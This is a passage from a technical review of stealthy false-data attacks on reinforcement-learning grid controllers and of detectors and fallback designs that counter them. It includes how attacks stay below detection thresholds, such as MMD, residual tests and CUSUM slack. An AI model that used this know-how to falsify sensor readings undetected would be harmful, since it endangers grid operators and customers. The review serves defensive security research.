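On the 20-level controller, the obvious attack added 2.39 to consumption, about 95 times as much as the restrained attack. But the controllers save only about 0.12 without an attack, so the restrained attack still cancelled most of the saving for the two controllers that could choose any rate. It also raised the SAC controller's daily peaks by 0.273, which could be more serious for the grid than the extra consumption if many houses were attacked at once.

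Broda-Milian and colleagues describe the comparison with the original data as the best case for detection, since a real defender would have only historical data. But this comparison made the MMD test easier for an attack to pass. Each altered observation is a near copy of an original from the same hour, so the two sets share the same weather and days. The two halves of the clean baseline contain different hours, and chance differences between those hours raise their MMD. An attack could therefore change every observation and still score below the baseline. A defender who had the originals could find the attack by subtracting them from the readings.

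### Changes from one hour to the next

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) ignores the order of the observations. Suppose four hourly temperatures are 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 degrees, and an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.3. The readings become 10.3, 9.8, 10.5 and 10.0. Their average is the same and each is an ordinary temperature, but the change from hour to hour is now 0.5 or 0.7 degrees instead of 0.1.

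When Broda-Milian and colleagues applied MMD to the size of the hour-to-hour changes, it clearly separated the attacked data from the clean data, with a *p*-value of 0%, even though 97.6% of the changes in the attacked data were within the normal range. MMD compares how often changes of each size occur, so it can detect an attack in which individual changes are normal but their frequencies are not.

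The researchers do not make clear whether the 97.6% refers to whole observations or to individual features, and this affects how useful the out-of-range changes would be to a defender. If it refers to whole observations, a simple range check would flag 2.4% of attacked hours, or about four a week. If it refers to features, an attacked hour would contain 0.74 out-of-range changes on average (2.4% of 31), and the check would raise alarms every day. The check would raise no false alarms on the clean year used to set the range, but the researchers did not test it on a new year.

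The successful test compared a whole year of attacked data with the true data for the same year. It does not show that a monitor could flag a single false observation or a few hours of them, which may be all an attacker needs to cause one large peak in demand. A defender would have to compare current readings with those of earlier years, and the two can differ for innocent reasons such as the weather or a new electric car.

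The attacker in this experiment also did not try to keep the changes smooth from hour to hour. An attacker who knew about the second test might do so, much as the illusory attacks on simulated robots matched whole sequences. In image recognition, stronger attacks have defeated MMD tests, as Broda-Milian and colleagues acknowledge. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for RL agents playing Atari games, where a new attack largely evaded a detector that uses MMD.

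### Discrete actions and the attacker's knowledge

Restricting the battery to 20 levels reduced the harm from the restrained attack by about three quarters, from 0.104 to 0.025 for the two PPO controllers. It barely reduced performance in normal operation, where the 20-level controller did about as well as SAC. One likely reason is that a small change in the network's output moves a continuous action immediately, whereas a discrete action stays the same until another level gets a higher score. In the earlier tests with a limit of 0.05, the attacker reversed the battery's direction in 95.7% of hours for SAC and 26.1% for the 20-level controller.

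The two PPO controllers are not perfectly comparable, because the continuous one needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward function to reach similar consumption. The SAC result is consistent with their comparison, but all the evidence comes from one simulated house.

Discrete actions have not protected RL controllers on other grid tasks. Chen and colleagues attacked a controller that chose among discrete ways of rerouting power, and its average reward fell by more than 75%. They found that the controller gave its top few actions very similar scores, so small changes to the readings could alter its choice. Switching a different power line may have a completely different effect, whereas a battery's levels are ordered, so moving to the next one does little harm.

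An attacker who knows less about the controller has to make larger changes to its readings. Broda-Milian and colleagues also tested a black-box attacker, who could record only the controller's observations and actions and used those records to train an imitation of it. This attacker had to change readings by about 0.13 to cancel the 20-level controller's saving, and by 0.05 to 0.06 for the continuous controllers. The researchers found that changes above 0.03 were statistically detectable in CityLearn, so by their measure all of these attacks would be visible over a year. Keeping the controller's parameters secret therefore makes a harmful attack easier to detect, but does not prevent one.

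The researchers also trained the 20-level controller against a simulated attacker. This reduced the damage from every attack they tested, but made the controller use more electricity when there was no attack. They do not generally recommend this training for a house, though they think it could suit a large storage plant.

### Voltage and congestion controllers

In studies of larger grids, researchers usually limited the size of the changes to the controller's inputs and assumed that this would keep them hidden. Chen and colleagues (2021) set the limit at 5% for their black-box attacker. On a simulated 39-bus grid, the attack lowered the average reward of one RL voltage controller from −1.42 to −8.21, while random noise of the same size lowered it only to −2.22. The average reward of a conventional controller, which planned ahead with a simplified model of the grid, fell only from −1.41 to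 −2.44 under attack.

Some of the averages are hard to interpret. A second RL controller on the 39-bus grid scored better with random noise than with clean data. Even without an attack, the rerouting controller lasted only about 18 steps on average. Chen and colleagues call their attack hard to detect, but they did not test it against a detector.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* reports a larger effect with a larger limit on the attacker's changes. A white-box attacker could change each voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit. Over about 1,200 hourly steps, voltage violations rose from 650 with clean data to 3,000 under a simple attack and 5,437 under one that refined its changes over several rounds. As in CityLearn, the size of the changes was a poor guide to the harm, since the refined attack caused more violations while pushing fewer readings to the limit (43.9%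 compared with 92.1%).

A limit of 0.1 is also large for a stealthy attack. It lets an attacker change a reading from 1.00 to 1.10, which is twice as far from nominal as the edge of the usual safe band. If the meters have 2% noise, this change is five times the noise, and a residual test with many surplus readings would probably detect it unless the changes were consistent with the grid equations.

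In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a controller that relieves overloaded lines on a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op, a simulator built for competitions in grid operation. Each run lasted up to 28 days, with a decision every five minutes. They limited the attack's changes to the controller's inputs to 10%, citing an earlier claim that state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. The attack changed fewer than 2 decisions in every 1,000 steps, and the controller kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time.

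A second attacker, trained by RL, cut the controller's reward and survival time to less than 30% of normal. But this attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, and the results do not separate the effect of those replacements from that of changes within the 10% limit. Simple checks might catch the replacements. The controller observes generation, load and line flows, and the power entering a substation has to match the power leaving it, so a false zero on a loaded line would upset that balance. Tjhay and colleagues intended both attacks to go unnoticed by human experts, but did not test whether they would.

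Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, cut the performance of competition-winning controllers by more than 90%. Their attacker disconnected power lines but did not alter the data, so there were no false readings to detect. In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, false measurements destabilized a group of cooperating RL controllers on a small isolated grid. The paper's main results concern the loss of control, not how likely the attack was to trigger an alarm.

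### Attacks tested against a detector

A few studies of RL grid controllers did consider existing safeguards. *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF* studies a controller that sets generator outputs so the grid can withstand the loss of a component. The attack respects the nonlinear grid equations, and the paper reports that it strongly influenced the controller while evading the standard bad-data test. The algebra of that test suggests that such evasion is possible.

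In *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), subtle manipulations significantly degraded an RL controller of voltage and frequency without triggering conventional monitoring. Large sensor attacks left the controller unable to observe the grid but were easier for operators to notice. The CityLearn experiments showed the same trade-off between damage and detectability, but here some of the subtle attacks altered the controller's reward signal instead of its measurements.

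The trade-off between effectiveness and stealth may be weaker for an attacker who accounts for the grid's physics. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that attacks borrowed from image recognition cannot be both highly effective and stealthy against learned detectors on a grid, because the false data must also obey physical constraints. But in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), an attack designed around those constraints evaded detectors 78% to 89% of the time on average. Neither result involves a learned controller.

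Attackers can also learn to avoid a particular detector. In *PHANTOM* (2025), attacking agents trained by RL against an electric-vehicle charging system eventually evaded its monitor, a neural network that examined readings over time. Spreading an attack across many agents can make it easier to detect. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), a study of cooperating RL agents outside the grid, a method that altered every agent's observations was among the most damaging but also the easiest to detect.

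The clearest measurements of detection during voltage control come from a system without RL. In *DynaTrust-VVC*, Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava (2026) simulated ten solar inverters on a 123-bus feeder, each using a droop rule with some coordination between neighbours. Each inverter's monitor checked whether a voltage change reported by a neighbour matched the change expected from the power flowing in and out. When an attacker suddenly lowered the readings at three buses by 0.035 per unit, the monitors raised an alarm one minute later in all 27 runs. A version that always trusted its neighbours missed the attack every time, because the false readings appeared to confirm each other.

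The monitors missed a false reading that drifted gradually and a replay of old data, both at a single bus. During the replay, the system's attempts to correct for tampering left control 24% worse, by the researchers' measure, than with no defence. The monitors also raised false alarms in 10.7% of inverter-minutes when solar output fell for ordinary reasons, which for ten inverters means about one false alarm active at any moment.

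## Using the controller's own uncertainty as an alarm

Many RL algorithms train two neural networks together. The policy chooses the action, and the *critic* predicts the *return*, which is the total reward from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. The critic mainly helps train the policy. If designers train several critics, differences between their predictions can also serve as an alarm. These differences tend to grow when an observation is unlike the training data, whether because of a heatwave or because someone has falsified the readings.

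*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses the uncertainty of an RL controller for a distribution network as an alarm and connects that alarm to a fallback controller. It is one of the few studies to test a detector on a grid controller trained by RL, although only in simulation.

### Two scores from a set of critics

Zhang's controller sets generators, batteries, capacitors and transformer taps every hour for a day. The reward is minus the operating cost, which covers energy bought from the main grid, local generation and losses in the wires. A separate penalty adds up violations of the voltage and line-loading limits. During training, Zhang subtracts a multiple of this penalty from the reward and adjusts the multiple according to how far the violations exceed a set tolerance. The critics predict the return computed from this penalized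 reward.

Weather and demand are partly random, so even a perfect critic could not predict the return exactly. Each of Zhang's critics therefore predicts a distribution of possible returns for an observation and an action. Zhang also runs each critic several times with *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network on each run, so the distributions differ slightly. In one test, five critics with four runs each gave 20 distributions.

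The *epistemic score* measures how much these distributions differ from each other. For *B* distributions *P*₁ to *P*_B,

EU = (1/*B*) Σ *W*₂(*P*_b, *P*\*)²

where *P*\* is the average distribution and *W*₂ is the Wasserstein distance. To calculate the squared distance between two distributions, line up their quantiles (the median of one with the median of the other, and so on), square the gaps and take the average:

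*W*₂(*P*, *P*′)² = ∫₀¹ [*Q*_P(τ) − *Q*_P′(τ)]² dτ

Here *Q*_P(τ) is the return that *P* falls below with probability τ. Averaging the quantiles of all *B* distributions gives *P*\*.

The *aleatoric score* is the average variance within the distributions, and is meant to measure the randomness that more training data could not remove:

AU = (1/*B*) Σ Var(*P*_b)

The table shows an invented example with three critics, each of which predicts two equally likely returns.

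| Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Epistemic score | Aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −17, −15 | −17.2, −15.2 | −16.8, −14.8 | 0.027 | 1 |
| −17, −15 | −21, −19 | −13, −11 | 10.67 | 1 |

In both rows the average distribution is (−17, −15). In the first row, critics 2 and 3 are 0.2 away from it at each quantile, so the squared distances are 0, 0.04 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.027. In the second row they are 4 away, so the squared distances are 0, 16 and 16, with a mean of 10.67. Each critic's two returns are 1 above and 1 below their midpoint, so the aleatoric score is 1 in both rows.

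The epistemic score also rises when critics predict the same average return but different levels of risk. Suppose one critic predicts (−17, −15) and another predicts (−19, −13). Both average −16, but the epistemic score is 1 because the second distribution is wider. A monitor that compared only the averages would not detect this difference.

The same epistemic score can mean different things for different controllers. The score depends on the size of the rewards and on a term Zhang adds to the training, which pushes the critics' average predictions apart so that the critics don't become copies of each other. Each trained set of critics therefore needs its own threshold.

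Zhang tested the aleatoric score by making the simulated environment more random, and the score generally rose as it should. Zhang does not report whether the epistemic score stayed level. If the epistemic score also rose, an ordinary day of broken cloud could set off the alarm.

### Setting the threshold and handing over control

Zhang sets the threshold on harmful cases instead of clean data. For each state in a hold-out set, Zhang compares the controller with a reference optimal policy that starts from the same state, and calculates two gaps:

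Δ*C* = max(0, controller's constraint cost − reference policy's constraint cost)

Δ*R* = max(0, reference policy's reward − controller's reward)

Both gaps count everything that follows from the starting state, with later steps discounted. A state is *critical* if either gap exceeds a set tolerance. Zhang chooses the share of critical states that the alarm may miss and sets the threshold at that quantile of the critical states' epistemic scores. If there were 100 critical states and the alarm could miss 10% of them, the threshold would be about the tenth-lowest score, and about 90 of the states would trigger the fallback.

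This method controls the miss rate, at least for states similar to those in the calibration set, but not the false alarm rate, which depends on how many harmless states also score above the threshold.

When the score for the policy's chosen action reaches the threshold, an optimal power flow program takes over and calculates the cheapest settings for the current hour that keep the modelled network within its limits. The full power-flow equations are hard to optimize, so the program uses a simplified convex version of them, with tap and capacitor settings restricted to whole steps. Because it plans only one hour ahead, its objective, unlike the policy's, does not reward saving battery energy for the evening peak.

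The arrangement follows a general pattern that *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes for systems that include deep learning. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Each application needs its own switching rule.

Few other grid controllers appear to use uncertainty as the switching rule. The closest example is the building heating and cooling controller in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024). It simulates several possible courses of action with a learned model, and hands over to a conventional rule-based controller if its predictions for all of them are too uncertain. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) also puts a separate program in front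 of an RL controller, but that program is a classifier that predicts whether the grid is congested. Falsified readings that hid congestion from the classifier could keep the controller from acting on it.

An uncertain controller could also hand over control gradually. *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026), which is not about grids, combines a planning program with a set of critics and reduces the critics' influence where their estimates differ. A gradual change avoids a sudden jump in the equipment's settings, but a moderately suspicious reading would still have some influence on the action.

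The alarm can also go to a person. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2021 competition in which grid-control programs could alert a human operator when they predicted that they would fail. Programs earned points for raising the alarm in reasonable time before a failure, and more for identifying the right area of the grid. To discourage constant alarms, the organizers limited how much of the operator's attention each program could use. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore alerts, and that an alarm connected to a fallback cannot guarantee safety on its own.

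### Detection compared with simpler methods

Zhang measured detection on a simulated low-voltage feeder with 907 buses, adapted from a standard European test network. The controller managed 102 generators, 13 batteries, 10 capacitor banks and a tap-changing transformer, and the feeder also had 51 solar units. Each 24-hour episode received one score.

Four conventional detectors served as baselines. All of them looked at *features*, the numbers that the policy network computes internally from an observation, and measured how unusual these were compared with features from normal operation:

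- **Kernel density estimation** places a small bump of probability at every normal point and adds them up. A new point is suspicious if the total there is low.
- **Nearest neighbours** measures the distance from a new point to the closest normal points, in this case the closest five.
- **A Gaussian mixture** describes the normal data as a few overlapping clusters, in this case four, and flags points that are unlikely under all of them.
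- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a point is from the average of the normal data, allowing for features that usually move together.

Allowing for correlation matters because two values can be rare in combination even when neither is unusual alone. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A point where both are 1 above average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0, while a point where one is 1 above and the other 1 below has a distance of about 4.5.

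| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of 11 critics | 0.986 | 5.80% |
| Disagreement of 9 critics | 0.981 | 5.86% |
| Disagreement of 7 critics | 0.971 | 6.07% |
| Disagreement of 5 critics | 0.979 | 7.83% |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.977 | 5.94% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 5.95% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.41% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.42% |

With 11 critics, disagreement detected anomalies slightly better than kernel density estimation. Measured by AUROC, it correctly ordered about 9 more pairs of normal and anomalous inputs in every 1,000. The two methods' FPR95 figures differ by 0.14 percentage points, and each has a reported spread of about 1 point, so the methods are effectively equal by that measure. With seven critics, disagreement had a lower AUROC than three of the four simpler methods. Zhang chose six critics as the default for training,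 so an operator would have to train nearly twice as many to get the best detection result.

Zhang does not state which of the two FPR95 conventions the study uses. If the 5.8% is the false-alarm rate, about one normal day in 17 would trigger an alarm. The scores also cover whole days, whereas the fallback rule has to decide every hour, so the results do not show how many hours of false data would pass before an alarm.

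### How much of this applies to tampering

The anomalous episodes included much more than tampering. Some had load surges, lost solar output or price spikes. Others had load or weather data from sources the controller had not trained on, artificially reshaped daily profiles, or random noise added to the sensor readings. Zhang pools all the anomalous episodes in the detection results and gives no separate detection rate for falsified data.

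A detector can have a high pooled AUROC and still detect tampering poorly. Because every type of anomaly is compared with the same normal episodes, the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by the number of episodes of that type. If tampering made up 10% of the anomalous episodes and the detector separated all the others perfectly, a pooled AUROC of 0.986 would mean an AUROC of 0.86 for tampering. If tampering made up only 5%, its AUROC would be 0.72. With that 5% share, a detector could also miss every attack and still catch 95% of the anomalies. Zhang does not give the proportions, so these figures only illustrate what is possible given the pooled result.

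Some of the other anomalies were probably easy to detect. The random sensor noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1.0, while the attacker could change a reading by at most 0.1. If both are on the same scale, as Zhang's notation implies, typical noise was several times larger than the largest falsification.

Counting noise as an anomaly makes sense if the aim is to hand over control whenever the policy may be unreliable. It helps less with finding an intruder, because a failing sensor would trigger the same alarm as an attack. Noise can also do less harm than an attack of the same size, as the CityLearn battery experiments showed.

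Zhang tested tampering separately on another simulated network, a 20 kV grid with two substations. The epistemic score generally rose across the 24 hours as the attacker took more steps to refine the false readings, especially for a white-box attacker. For a black-box attacker, it rose in several hours, with a different pattern. This is evidence that the score responds to falsified data, but Zhang reports no threshold and so no detection or false-alarm rate.

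Even that evidence may be too favourable, because the attackers searched for false observations that lowered the critics' predicted return, raised the predicted cost, or both. Since the critics evaluated the false observation, such an attack tends to make the grid look as if it is in trouble. A more harmful attack might make the grid look normal while leading the policy to the wrong action for its real state. The critics' estimates could easily agree in that case, because the false observation would be familiar. A detector that predicts the next measurement instead of the return might detect that the false observation did not follow from the previous one.

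The black-box attack also relied on repeated queries that revealed the critics' predicted return, whereas a controller in service would normally send out only its commands. Neither attack was designed to avoid the alarm by keeping the critics' disagreement low, so the study does not show how well the score would work against an adaptive attacker.

Zhang calibrated the alarm threshold on critical states from the load, solar and price scenarios, in which conditions were unusual but the readings were true. A harmful attack could produce less disagreement than a harmful load surge does. The 10% of critical calibration states that the alarm is allowed to miss is therefore a poor guide to the share of attacks it would miss.

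### Ranking harm

Disagreement among critics did much better than the simpler methods at identifying the anomalies that most reduced the controller's reward. Zhang ranked the anomalous episodes by each detector's score and by the reward the controller lost compared with the reference policy, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

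| Score | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with added constraint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' disagreement | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density estimation | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The correlations for the simpler methods varied by 0.2 to 0.4 between trained models, so they are all consistent with no relationship. A density detector can flag an unusual day, but an unusually mild, sunny day may be easy to manage. The critics predict reward and constraint cost, so their predictions are more likely to differ widely when a lot is at stake.

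That difference also makes the comparison somewhat uneven, because none of the baselines had information about reward. A natural alternative would be to rank episodes by the critics' predicted return, ignoring their disagreement. Zhang does not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from uncertainty and how much from the critics predicting a low return.

Better ranking should let the operator hand fewer episodes to the fallback for the same protection. With the permitted share of misses at 10%, the fallback took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the critical constraint-cost gap and 90.7% of the reward gap. Raising the permitted share to 20% reduced takeovers to 61.5% of episodes, and the fallback then removed 88.0% of the constraint-cost gap.

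The epistemic score improves on random selection, but most of the benefit at either setting comes from using the fallback so often. If the fallback closed the whole gap in every episode it handled, choosing 75.8% of episodes at random would remove about 75.8% of the gap on average. The epistemic score therefore added about 18 percentage points at the first setting and 26 at the second.

The 75.8% is not a false-alarm rate, because Zhang does not separate normal episodes from anomalous ones in this test. The study also does not show how much an operator would lose by always running the fallback. Zhang contrasts the fallback with the policy's fast decisions but gives no solution times, and a controller that acts once an hour could probably wait for an optimization program to finish. A grid that needs faster decisions or has a larger network might have more reason to prefer the policy.

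### A fallback that reads the same data

Handing over control helps against tampering only if the fallback has more accurate information about the grid than the policy had. In Zhang's formula, the fallback receives the current state of the network. In a simulation, that could be the true state or the falsified one, and the paper does not specify which the fallback received during an attack. On a real feeder, only the reported state would be available.

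The effect depends on which readings the attacker changed. An optimal power flow program calculates voltages from loads, generation and the network model, so a false voltage reading might affect its output less than the policy's. Zhang's attackers could alter voltages, line loadings, the exchange with the main grid and device telemetry, but apparently not the load and solar forecasts.

Device telemetry could still mislead the fallback. For example, one of the batteries in Zhang's smaller test holds 2 MWh and can discharge at 0.5 MW. If it is 10% full but an attacker reports 50%, the program may plan to discharge it at full power for the next hour, because it appears to hold 1 MWh. The battery actually holds 0.2 MWh and would run out after 24 minutes, leaving the feeder without that support for the rest of the hour.

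False load readings would affect the program more directly. Researchers have studied this as *load redistribution attacks* on transmission grids without learned controllers. The attacker reports more load at some buses and less at others, keeping the total the same and adjusting the reported power flows to match. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) explains that the operator's optimization program then sends generators the wrong instructions, which can raise costs, cut off customers or overload lines.

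In one simulation in *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021), the operator's screen showed a secure grid after the generators had followed the new instructions. But losing one more component could actually have caused five violations, the worst being an overflow of 112.2% on the line the attacker had targeted. A fallback controller that solved the same kind of problem with the same false loads could make the same mistake.

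Attacks of this kind do not always cause physical damage. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) tested them on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid, operated so that it could withstand the loss of any one component. The attacks caused overloads only after such a loss. To do damage, an attacker would need to control a large share of the measurements and physically disable a component. A distribution feeder may not have this safety margin. Zhang's 907-bus feeder is radial, so each customer has only one path to the substation, and the feeder cannot withstand the loss of a line in the same way.

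### Giving the fallback better data

One possible repair is to reconstruct the readings before the fallback uses them. *An Enhanced Energy Management System Including a Real-Time Load-Redistribution Threat Analysis Tool* (Kaviani and Hedman, 2020) presents a tool for transmission grids that flags a load redistribution attack and identifies the lines it affects. The tool then estimates the true loads and adds flow limits for those lines to the optimization program that dispatches the generators. If the tool has recognized the attack, the operator can keep using such a program without fully trusting the reported loads.

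*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) reconstructs loads by combining noisy measurements with a model of how the grid changes over time. In simulation, a rule-based controller kept the grid running substantially longer when it used the corrected loads. The study also applies the method to an RL controller. However, it deals with noise and uncertain demand, not tampering. A method that assumes errors are random could include a consistent falsification in its estimate.

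Another approach limits the harm without relying on an alarm. *On the Use of Safety Critical Control for Cyber-Physical Security* (2023) adds a *control barrier function* to conventional frequency control. This mathematical condition restricts the controller's actions as the system approaches an unsafe state. On a testbed, it reduced the effect of falsified signals meant to make protective relays disconnect equipment unnecessarily, without interfering with normal recovery from disturbances.

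Independent sensors are a more fundamental fix because they can supply measurements that the attacker cannot change. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out how many a system needs. Its setting is mobile phone networks, but the design follows the same Simplex pattern as Zhang's. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, a monitor that steps in only near the safety limit can keep the system safe against an attacker who controls any *q* measurement channels if and only if removing any 2*q* channels would still leave enough to determine the safety-relevant quantities.

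Three voltmeters on the same bus illustrate where the 2*q* comes from. If they read 0.96, 0.96 and 1.06 and the attacker can control only one, the true voltage must be 0.96. With only two voltmeters, reading 0.96 and 1.06, either could be false. The monitor must then either risk missing a danger or interrupt a controller that may be working safely. Better software cannot resolve this, because both explanations fit the data exactly.

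The requirement is weaker if the operator knows in advance which channels are secure. If those channels alone determine the state, an attacker who falsifies all the others still cannot mislead the monitor. In Al-Eryani's example network, increasing the number of secure counters to three let the monitor tolerate six corrupted channels instead of two. This agrees with the earlier state estimation result that securing enough meters rules out a consistent injection. On a feeder, the useful trusted sensors would be those that show whether any voltage is near its limit, and both the monitor and the fallback would need to use them.

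Even with trusted sensors, an attacker may be able to trigger the fallback by pushing the system close to the limit at which the monitor intervenes. This could be easier in Zhang's design, since any false data that made the critics disagree strongly enough would trigger it. The fallback therefore has to be good enough to run for long periods. An attacker gains little by forcing the switch if the fallback performs about as well as the RL controller, as droop control did in the vehicle-to-grid study.

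## Predicting the next measurement and comparing detectors

Critics may agree about a false observation that resembles their training data. A *dynamics model*, usually a neural network trained on clean data, predicts the next observation from the last observation and action, and this prediction can be compared with the reported observation. If the controller lowers a tap and the reported voltage downstream rises sharply, the report is suspicious even if both voltages are ordinary. The test of hour-to-hour changes that exposed the CityLearn attack also compared successive readings, but it did not account for the controller's actions.

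Researchers have compared many such detectors on RL controllers, but none of the results below come from a power grid. The controllers landed simulated spacecraft, moved simulated robots, played games or defended a computer network.

### Scoring the surprise

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced the *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM). It consists of several networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution for the next observation. In the version that Mittag and colleagues tested, each network draws several possible next observations from its distribution. The score is the squared distance between the observation that arrives and the closest draw:

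*z*(*t*) = min over *m*, *k* of ‖*s*(*t*+1) − *ŝ*ₘₖ(*t*+1)‖²

Here *ŝ*ₘₖ(*t*+1) is draw *k* from network *m*, given the observation *s*(*t*) and the action *a*(*t*).

Suppose the draws for one voltage on the example feeder are 0.985, 0.988, 0.991 and 0.996. A reported voltage of 0.993 is 0.002 from the closest draw, so its score is 0.000004. A reported voltage of 1.030 is 0.034 away and scores 0.001156, almost 300 times as much. Using the closest draw avoids false alarms about outcomes that the model predicted as possible. But if the model's predictions are very uncertain, the draws spread out, and a false reading is more likely to land near one of them.

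PEDM checks whether each change in state is plausible, not whether the state is familiar. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) criticizes this kind of detector for missing states that were rare in the controller's training. The same weakness could help an attacker who adds 0.03 to a voltage reading and keeps that offset in place. The first false reading stands out, but the model then uses it to predict the next one. If voltages normally change little between steps, later false readings will be close to the model's predictions and look correct.

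An *autoencoder* can check the observation itself. It is a pair of networks: an encoder *f* compresses the input *x* into fewer numbers, and a decoder *g* tries to rebuild it. The score is the reconstruction error:

*z* = ‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))‖²

After training on clean data, the autoencoder should reconstruct normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly. In the earlier three-sensor example, a linear autoencoder with two internal numbers could learn that sensor 1 minus sensor 2 equals sensor 3. Adding 0.02 to sensor 1 alone would give an error of about 0.00013. Adding 0.02 to both sensor 1 and sensor 3 would give no error, so this detector misses a consistent injection, as the residual test does.

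### Adding up small surprises

A small falsification may never produce one large score, but it can produce many slightly high ones. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) rule adds them up:

*g*(*t*) = max(0, *g*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*) − *v* − *k*)

In this formula, *e* is the latest error or score, *v* is its normal average, and *k* is a slack that keeps ordinary noise from building up. An alarm goes off when *g* passes a threshold. If *g* starts at 0 and the slack is half a standard deviation, successive errors of −0.3, 1.4, 0.2 and 2.1 standard deviations from the average would give *g* values of 0, 0.9, 0.6 and 2.2.

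A common threshold is five standard deviations. The statistical software maker JMP has published a table that compares the average number of samples before an alarm under this rule and under a Shewhart chart. In its usual form, a Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single sample is more than three standard deviations from the average.

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
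|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum grows by 0.5 per sample on average, so it reaches five after about ten samples. The figure of 465 samples between false alarms, which also appears in the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, is for a chart with one sum for increases and another for decreases. The one-sided rule above would raise half as many false alarms, or about one every 930 samples.

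930 samples span 39 days for a measurement taken hourly, or 62 minutes for one that SCADA polls every four seconds. A monitor that ran a one-sided sum on each of 100 independent hourly measurements would raise a false alarm about every nine hours. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

The table also assumes that errors are independent from one sample to the next. On a feeder, an unexpectedly hot afternoon could push the errors in the same direction for hours and set off the alarm without an attack. An attacker who knew the rule could also keep the shift below the slack. With a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, the two-sided chart would take 139 samples on average to raise an alarm, or nearly six days of hourly readings.

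### Eight detectors on a simulated landing

OOD-RL-Bench tests these methods on an RL controller for the LunarLander game. Each observation has eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and the controller fires one of three engines or none. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine kinds of anomaly. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomalies started at step 166.

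The next table averages each detector's results over the nine anomalies. A useless detector would have an FPR95 of about 95%, and one that never raised an alarm would have a delay of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
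| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

The time-series detector summarizes a window of recent observations with statistics such as averages, ranges and slopes. Ensemble disagreement measures the spread of several networks' predictions without comparing them with what happened. Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly similar runs move apart.

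PEDM ranked anomalous steps above clean ones most reliably but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data, and many anomalous steps scored above normal but below that maximum. A lower threshold would have detected anomalies sooner but raised more false alarms.

CUSUM did no better than chance. This is likely because a lander's readings change throughout a normal descent, so CUSUM's running sum can grow in clean runs too. CUSUM might do better on prediction errors, because a model has already removed the expected changes from them.

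The averages hide large differences between anomalies. For each one, the table below gives the detector with the highest AUROC.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| Readings replaced with zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
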